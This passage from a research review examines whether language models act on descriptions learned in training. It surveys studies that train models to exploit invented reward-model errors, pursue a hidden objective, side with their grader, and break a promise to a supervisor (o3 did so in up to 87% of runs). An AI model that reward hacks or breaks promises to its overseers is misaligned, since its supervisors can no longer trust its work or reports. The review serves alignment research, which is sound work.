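Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, studied retrieval more directly. Their first experiments had nothing like description-demonstration pairs. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B, an open model, on facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo", then tested whether it would say that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. In a second dataset, the new fact was the second step of the inference instead of the first. The model learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, then had to name the mayor of the city that contains a particular temple.

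Feng and colleagues divide the parts of the model involved into three groups. Informative components store the new fact as changes to their weights. Upstream components process the prompt so that it activates the stored fact, and downstream components turn the result into an answer, for instance by going from Tokyo to Japanese. They call the upstream and downstream components extractive structures. To find these components, they estimated how replacing weights or activity in one part of the model would change the model's answer.

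They then froze some layers during fine-tuning, so the model had to store the facts in the others. The scores below are the average rank of the right answer among the options, where 0 means the model always ranked it first.

| Frozen layers | Language of John Doe's city | Mayor of the temple's city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

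The model recalled the trained facts perfectly in the first three rows, but what it could infer from them depended on which layers stored them. Inferring the language required the fact to be in an earlier layer, so that later layers could process the city further, while naming the mayor required the fact to be in a later layer, after the model had identified the temple's city. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* also finds that models retrieve fine-tuned facts by two routes, one while processing the name and one just before the answer. Where and when a model retrieves a fact could therefore explain why it can recite Pangolin's description without being able to act on it.

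### Pairs and transplanted weights

Feng and colleagues propose that extractive structures form when a model is trained on an implication of a fact it has already stored. The model can either memorise the implication or learn to derive it from the stored fact. To test this, they ran a second set of experiments that did include pairs. They invented two relations, "dax" and "wug", and assigned an animal to each city. If Tokyo's animal is the tiger, "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger".

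The researchers trained the model on both kinds of statement for one set of people, then on only the "dax" statements for new people. The model could infer the new people's animals if the facts had come before their implications in the first stage, or if the two had been mixed. When all the implications came before the facts, it did much worse, although it had learned every training statement. The pattern was similar in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B. The small remaining ability to make these inferences after implications-first training suggests a further mechanism, which the researchers could not identify.

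Jiang and colleagues got a different result with film articles, where training on questions worked better before the article than after it. This may be because an article contains many facts, so it helps to learn beforehand what questions will be asked, whereas a "dax" statement contains only one. With a "dax" statement, the model lacks a way to get from the city to the animal, and it can learn this from the implications only if it has already learned which city each person goes with.

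The best evidence for retrieval comes from transplanting weights. Feng and colleagues trained one copy of OLMo on the "dax" facts and then on their implications, and recorded how the second stage changed the weights. They trained another copy on the same 80 names with different cities, and no implications. Then they added the recorded change to the second copy:

$$W_{\text{graft}} = W_{F'} + \big(W_{F,\,\text{Impl}} - W_F\big).$$

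The average rank of the animals implied by the altered facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. When the transplanted change came from a model trained on the implications without the facts, the average rank was 8.38.

The second copy stored its facts without training on any implications, so the implications can't have affected how it learned those facts. They must have supplied something that makes stored facts usable. This result is less ambiguous than the success of the retroactive order, which leaves open whether the auxiliary descriptions mattered, whereas here the weight change was far less useful when it came from implications that the model could not connect to known facts.

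The transplant also carried over some memorised implications, with the original animals reaching an average rank of 3.30. More importantly for held-out tasks, the experiment shows transfer only to new pairings of people and cities, not to new tasks, because the altered facts matched the same cities and animals with different people. The transplanted weights had to contain the link from Tokyo to the tiger. Similarly, training would have to show some chatbot answering in German before a new German-speaking chatbot could benefit in the same way.

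### Learning shared associations

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, also used pairs. They fine-tuned five models on a fact about each of a set of invented people, and on the matching implication for only 20% of them. Some associations were real, such as living in Paris and speaking French. Others were false or arbitrary, such as between a person's profession and a colour. They then measured the average rank of the right implication for the other 80%, where lower is again better.

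| Model | City and language | City and wrong language | Country and code | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The ten candidate answers were five facts and five implications. A model that had learned only that the answer should be a colour, and guessed among the colours, would average a rank of 2. Most of the results for invented associations were better than that, but a few only narrowly, so learning the type of answer could account for part of the performance. The nearly perfect results for real languages are little evidence about the effect of pairs, because Feng and colleagues' model made the same kind of inference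 without them.

Huang and colleagues explain the associations with a simplified, one-layer transformer. An ordinary transformer uses two separate matrices, the value and output matrices, to carry information from earlier words to its prediction. They compared this design with one that combines the two into a single matrix. Both designs can represent the same solutions, and both learned the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices got the implications it wasn't trained on right.

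A small table shows why. Suppose Ann and Raul both live in Paris, and training says that Ann speaks French but says nothing about Raul's language:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows are Ann and Raul, the columns are Paris and French, and $x$ is the strength of Raul's link to French. Gradient descent on the combined matrix favours a solution with a small sum of squared entries, which gives $x = 0$. With separate matrices, it favours a small *nuclear norm*, a measure that is low when a few shared patterns can account for the whole table. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm of this table is $\sqrt{4 + (1 - x)^2}$, which is smallest at $x = 1$, where Raul's row has the same pattern as Ann's.

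In the full analysis, the right answer's lead over any wrong one for an untrained person is at least

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{train}}}{m_{\text{test}}}},\; 1\right\},$$

where $m_{\text{train}}$ and $m_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of people with and without the implication in training, for each fact. The training examples have a lead of at least 1 on the same scale. With 20% of people in the first group, the bound is $\sqrt{0.2/0.8} = 0.5$, so even a small share of pairs can have a large effect. Gradient descent fills in the pattern whether or not the fact causes the implication, which is why Huang and colleagues think the same mechanism produces both correct inferences and false ones.

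This could explain why ordinary training on pairs would generalise at all, without any special algorithm. But it depends on training examples that link each fact to its implication. It would predict that a new chatbot described as answering in capitals behaves like Heron, but not that Pangolin will answer in German, because no auxiliary chatbot in the example connects Pangolin's description to German replies.

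### Concepts the model already has

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from 2025, on examples with no paired descriptions, then tested whether it could describe what the examples had in common. After training on many choices between a risky and a safe option, for example, the model had to say whether it was inclined to take risks. In other tasks, it had to identify a disguised city from its distances to other places, or a disguised function from its outputs.

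They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In most of their tasks, these weights added nearly the same direction to the model's activity whatever the input text. Researchers call such a fixed addition a steering vector. Training a single vector directly worked about as well as LoRA, or better. For the model trained to choose safe options, the words most closely associated with the vector included "cautious" and words in several languages for lowering or reducing.

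Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents the relevant concept and uses it for many purposes, so fine-tuning only has to push the model's activity towards that representation. This then affects both how the model describes itself and what it chooses. The explanation does not cover every case. In one task, the model had to act riskily only when a trigger was present, and then report that it had such a trigger. It learned the behaviour almost perfectly, but with either method it was worse than the original model at reporting the trigger.

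A similar process could lead from a description to behaviour. Training on "The Pangolin AI replies in German" might link the model's existing representation of German to Pangolin's name, and that could be enough to change its replies without any auxiliary pairs. With ten chatbots that have different tasks, this could work through one vector per chatbot name, but not through a single vector applied to everything. For the cities and functions, the researchers similarly added the vector only where the code name appeared.

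This seems most plausible for tasks that correspond to a single familiar concept. It is much less plausible for a randomly generated program such as Vondar, because the model is unlikely to already represent that combination of steps.

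## Do large chat models still need the pairs?

Chat models such as Claude and GPT-4o have had far more training than the GPT-3 models in the first chatbot experiment, including a lot of practice at following instructions, so they might be able to act on a description without any auxiliary demonstrations. The best evidence that they still need demonstrations comes from an experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to give a model a known but hidden aim so that others could practise detecting it. Their training method is also a good test of description-demonstration pairs.

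### Fifty-two errors in a reward model

Developers often train chat models on scores from a reward model, a second network that imitates human raters' judgements. The imitation is imperfect, so a reply that people wouldn't like can still get a high score. Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors of this kind and generated documents about a fictitious Oxford study that found them. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish, and to travel advice that recommends bottled water, even where the tap water is safe.

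The researchers started from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024 that had already finished its normal chat training. They then trained it in three stages:

1. **Documents.** The model read 522,670 documents once each, about 10,000 per error. They included company memos, paper abstracts and webinar transcripts.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model trained on about 74,000 replies to ordinary chat requests. More than half of the replies exploited at least one of 47 errors.
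3. **Reinforcement learning.** For another 100 steps, replies earned a reward for exploiting the same 47 errors.

The documents serve as descriptions and the replies as demonstrations, so the 47 errors are auxiliary tasks and the other five are held-out tasks. The documents came first, so this is the retroactive order. According to the documents about the held-out errors, reward models give higher scores to Spanish replies that include a colour word, Chinese replies that compliment the user, poems followed by extra rhyming lines about the task, and discussions of law that end with advice to call 911. They give lower scores to discussions of the environment that mention climate change. The researchers tried to remove every supervised training example in which one of these five errors could have come up, such as all the Spanish ones.

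In the test, the model answered ordinary chat requests, and a second model checked which errors each reply could have exploited and which it did exploit. The table gives the share of opportunities that the model took:

| Stage | 47 practised errors | Five held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 33% | 34% |
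| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The first row is well above zero because an ordinary model sometimes does these things anyway. Some recipes contain chocolate for good reason.

Training on the documents alone raised the model's use of the held-out errors by only three points, which is within the margin of error. Yet the model had learned the documents' content. On multiple-choice questions about them, it gave the right answer an average probability of 90%, up from 42% before training. Its use of the held-out errors more than doubled, but only when it practised exploiting the other 47.

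Marks and colleagues also trained a control model without the documents, using only the other two stages. It scored 20% on the held-out errors, so practising 47 odd behaviours doesn't make a model adopt five more that it has never read about.

But this control also leaves out the documents about the held-out errors, and without them the model can't learn that a Spanish reply should contain a colour word. The control therefore doesn't show whether the model needed the documents about the 47 demonstrated errors. To test that, one could keep the documents about the five held-out errors, remove the rest, and demonstrate the 47 as before. If the held-out rate still reached 45%, the demonstrations would be working without matching descriptions.

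The training data may also have included some demonstrations of the held-out errors. In a manual review, the researchers found a small number of replies that exploited one. The control would have trained on such replies too, and it barely changed, but the documents could have made those replies easier to learn from. The researchers therefore went directly from the documents to reinforcement learning in another run, and the model still came to exploit the held-out errors more often. This run may also have included demonstrations, because a reply that exploited a practised error earned its reward even if it also exploited a held-out one. Two other choices of five held-out errors gave similar results.

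### Could the model already use what it had read?

The 20% measured after training on the documents probably understates what documents can do on their own. Marks and colleagues put a tag in front of each document so that the model would be less likely to produce similar text unprompted. They mention in a footnote that training without the tag does raise the rate of exploitation.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI similarly found, in early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, that models could answer direct questions about synthetic documents but often didn't use them in other tasks. They dropped the tag from their own documents because training with it partly suppressed the knowledge whenever the tag was absent.

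The documents about reward models also gave Claude no reason to exploit the errors. They describe the errors as mistakes and stress that users don't want the results. A helpful assistant that has learned that reward models wrongly favour chocolate should still leave chocolate out of an onion soup. Pangolin's description, by contrast, states what Pangolin itself does.

A model that had read only the documents could use them when the researchers gave it a reason to. To produce the replies for supervised fine-tuning, they told such a model, trained without the tag, to get the highest reward-model score it could, and let it plan each reply in a hidden scratchpad. They then deleted the instruction and the plan, and trained on the request and the reply. The written plan helped the model recall the errors and apply them, so this was not out-of-context reasoning in the strict sense. Still, it suggests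 that much of what the demonstrations taught was to do, unprompted and without a written plan, what the model could already do on request.

That makes the experiment weaker evidence about Pangolin than it first appears. It shows that demonstrations can turn knowledge of what a reward model scores highly into behaviour, but not that a large chat model would fail to answer in German as Pangolin if it were trained on the description without demonstrations.

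### The same documents with Llama

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open chat model from 2024, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025). They used the same documents without the tag and again held out five errors. They replaced reinforcement learning with DPO, treating the answer that exploited more of the practised errors as the better one in each pair.

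They tested the model on 100 requests per error, each written so that exploiting the error would be easy and plainly inappropriate. As in the original experiment, DPO made the model exploit the held-out errors substantially more than it did after training on the documents alone. Supervised fine-tuning on only the better answers made it exploit the practised errors more, but the held-out errors less than it did after the documents alone.

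Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter caused this. It was supposed to remove every example in which a held-out error was relevant, but it was probably better at catching replies that exploited an error than replies that could have exploited one and didn't. The remaining data would then include examples such as Spanish replies without a colour word, and supervised training would teach the model to write more of them. DPO is less prone to this problem because it learns from the difference between two answers, and neither answer in such a pair would contain the colour word.

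If they are right, the leftover examples worked like the mismatched pairs in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment. A few such examples could plausibly outweigh whatever the model learned from the matched pairs. The result also fits Cook and colleagues' finding that DPO worked much better than supervised training for a model already trained on the programs.

The replication has no control without the documents, so it adds less evidence about what the descriptions contributed. It does show that demonstrating some errors increased the use of others in a second model family, though this effect depended on the training method.

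### One aim or a general habit

All 52 errors are part of the same story, so a model could have learned a single aim, to do whatever reward models like, and then used the descriptions to find out what they like. This would still be more than recall, because the model would be acting on five descriptions that no training example had demonstrated. But it wouldn't have learned to act on descriptions in general, and the aim wouldn't help with Pangolin, whose task has nothing to do with reward models.

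Tests by Marks and colleagues support this reading. They gave the model several news articles in its prompt, one of which reported a new preference, such as a liking for code blocks, and then asked about a different article. In some prompts the preference belonged to reward models, and in others to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or people learning English. Before the model was trained on demonstrations, reward models' preferences influenced it about as much as the other groups' did. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the extra influence of reward models' preferences grew by 11 percentage points during training. If the model had learned to act on whatever it read, the other groups' preferences would have gained just as much influence.

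However, the comparison is imperfect because this extra influence also grew in the control that never read the documents. The growth there was smaller on average, and Marks and colleagues could not explain it.

In Llama, the extra influence of reward models grew only slightly, and the margins of error largely overlapped. Llama exploited the held-out errors but did not clearly learn the broader aim. It may have learned something narrower, such as doing what is on the Oxford study's list, which includes the five held-out errors but none of the new ones in the prompt.

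Sheshadri and colleagues also examined Llama with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features. One feature was active both when the model exploited quite different errors, such as quoting a country's population for no reason or recommending films, and when it processed text about the Oxford study. We would expect this if a single aim linked them. However, the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical text in the original Llama, and its activity alone doesn't show that it causes the behaviour.

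Højmark and colleagues provide better evidence that demonstrations can teach an aim. They measured how far a model sides with its grader, the automated process that scores its work in training, against some other party, such as its users. They trained two copies of the model on synthetic documents. For the first copy, the documents said that the grader prefers one style of Python code, $f$, and that the other party $D$ prefers the opposite style, $\neg f$. For the second copy, they swapped the two preferences. The measure is the difference in how often the copies use style $f$:

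$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

Here $R$ is the share of answers in style $f$, and $G$ is the grader. A positive gap means the grader's preference has more influence. A gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both parties or that they influence it equally, so a small gap doesn't prove the documents had no effect.

To check the measure, the researchers first made three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model from 2025. They trained each version on examples of pleasing a different party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). In these examples, the model could read the parties' preferences in files while it worked. The researchers then trained each version on the synthetic documents about code style.

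On short Python tasks, every version sided with the party it had learned to please. For instance, when the choice was between two ways of building a list, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points. The version trained to please users had the weakest preference for its own party, and on average it sided slightly with the grader in the other three sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the original model's existing lean towards the grader and to less successful training.

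All three versions read the same kinds of document, so the demonstrations must have determined whose described preferences the model acted on. This is the proactive order, and it supports the single-aim reading of the Claude experiment.

Højmark and colleagues also found that a model's aim can't be identified from one description at a time. When the documents gave only one party's preference, the model's style changed by about the same amount whichever party it was. For example, the version that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style described as required by EU law, reasoning that the leadership would want to comply. From that result alone, one might have concluded that the model had learned to act on descriptions in general.

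### Models trained only on descriptions

The experimenters gave the unmodified gpt-oss-120b no auxiliary demonstrations, but it also acted on the documents. For the two ways of building a list, its average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points. The average was 86 points for a version of the same model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained to reward hack. Similar training raised the gap for Kimi K2.5, another open model, only from 2 to 15 points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that these results match Redwood's own impression of how thoroughly each model had learned to reward hack.

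They also tested versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in a run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish the work without that tool. The documents said either that the grader rewards honesty and OpenAI's leadership wants the task completed, or the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

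| Version of o3 | Grader rewards honesty | Grader rewards completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 24% | 40% |
| Late in training | 9% | 87% |

A difference of 78 points is very large for training that contained no demonstrations of the behaviour. The researchers' documents described only what the parties reward, not how models respond, since a model could imitate a described response. But the 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before training on any of the documents. The large effect came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty, which nearly stopped the model from breaking its promise, as it usually did. It is probably easier to train a model to keep or drop a familiar behaviour than to perform a task like Aardvark's for the first time.

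The o3 models also reasoned in writing before they acted. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late version recalls a sentence about the leadership's view of broken promises as though reading from a document, then works out what the grader would want. We can't tell from this test what the model would have done without this recite-then-act route.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* also used descriptions alone, with 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots. When GPT-4o saw one or more German replies in its prompt and had to say which chatbot it was, it named Pangolin at least 84% of the time, though it already did so 49% of the time with no replies in its prompt. It couldn't identify the other two chatbots, and seeing replies in Axolotl's style, full of words that begin with vowels, made it less likely to call itself Axolotl.

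The second experiment in *Out-of-Context Abduction* is closer to a test of behaviour. As described earlier, GPT-4o with the descriptions used as many of these words after four rounds of training as a model without them used after seven. Each round had 50 replies, so the descriptions saved about 150 demonstrations. They made Axolotl's style easier to learn, but only after some training on demonstrations, as the advantage became statistically significant only in the fourth round.

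The documents most like Pangolin's descriptions are those in Hu, Wright and colleagues' *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, the Anthropic experiment mentioned in the opening section. They are about how Claude itself behaves, whereas the documents in the grader experiments are about what someone else rewards. Training on the documents about Claude could either increase or decrease reward hacking, presumably depending on whether they described Claude as prone to it. This counts against the idea that a description needs demonstrations to have any effect on behaviour. However, Hu and colleagues present the results as preliminary, and models already learn to reward hack in ordinary training.

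### Has earlier training already supplied the pairs?

These results may differ because instruction tuning had already trained the chat models on pairs. GPT-3 had no such training, which would explain why it did so little with descriptions alone. But learning to follow an instruction in the prompt doesn't necessarily teach a model to use one it read much earlier in training.

The three versions of gpt-oss-120b practised pleasing a party whose preferences they could read in context, and then acted on preferences they knew only from training. This suggests that practice with descriptions in context sometimes carries over to descriptions learned in training. Written reasoning could explain this. A model that writes "the grader prefers list comprehensions" has put what it remembers into its context, where its practice at following instructions applies. It only has to recall the right description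 at the right moment.

The o3 results fit this more loosely. The later version responded much more strongly than the earlier one to documents about the grader, so earlier training clearly affects what a model does with new descriptions. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence on code style also tended to grow during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less. A general improvement in learning from documents would have widened those gaps too. However, the training was reinforcement learning, not instruction tuning, and may just have taught the model to look for what earns reward, which is again one aim.

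Other evidence suggests that instruction tuning can't fully replace the pairs. Cook and colleagues' models had already learned to follow instructions, yet they could do almost nothing with the code of a new program until they had trained on pairs, even when they could reason in writing. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also finished its chat training. Feng and colleagues found that their model drew some two-step inferences from new facts without any pairs, which they attribute to pretraining.

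The number of documents may explain part of the disagreement. Cook and colleagues' models were trained on the code of each new program about five times, whereas Højmark and colleagues generated about 4,600 documents for each preference of each party. In the research on biographies, varied text made up for the lack of early questions, and thousands of memos, articles and transcripts could likewise make up for missing demonstrations. The kind of task matters as well. Whenever descriptions alone worked on a chat model, the model already showed the behaviour some of the time, such as using for-loops or breaking a promise, and the description only had to make it more or less frequent. Running Vondar is harder because the model has to carry out a new sequence of steps.

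Marks and colleagues, Sheshadri and colleagues and *Out-of-Context Abduction* all started from finished chat models, so none of them can show what chat training contributed. A direct test would train the base and chat versions of one model on the same descriptions, with and without auxiliary pairs. If instruction tuning has already supplied the pairs, adding more should help the base version a lot and the chat version very little. Both versions would need the same few examples of the answer format in the prompt, because a base model might otherwise fail by not answering the question. Ideally, the test would also use a current model, since Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o all date from 2024.

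The question matters to developers who train a model on a written specification of how it should behave, as Li, Wichers and colleagues do, because they can demonstrate some of the rules but never every situation the specification covers. The Claude experiment gives some reason to hope that demonstrating part of a specification helps with the rest, provided that the model infers one purpose behind all of it. The Llama replication shows how this could fail if some demonstrations ignore an undemonstrated rule where it applies. A good test would demonstrate the rules on one subject, such as honesty, and then measure whether the model follows the rules on an unrelated one, such as when to ask the user for clarification. It would need one comparison model trained on the whole specification without demonstrations, and another trained on the demonstrations but on the text of only the tested rules.
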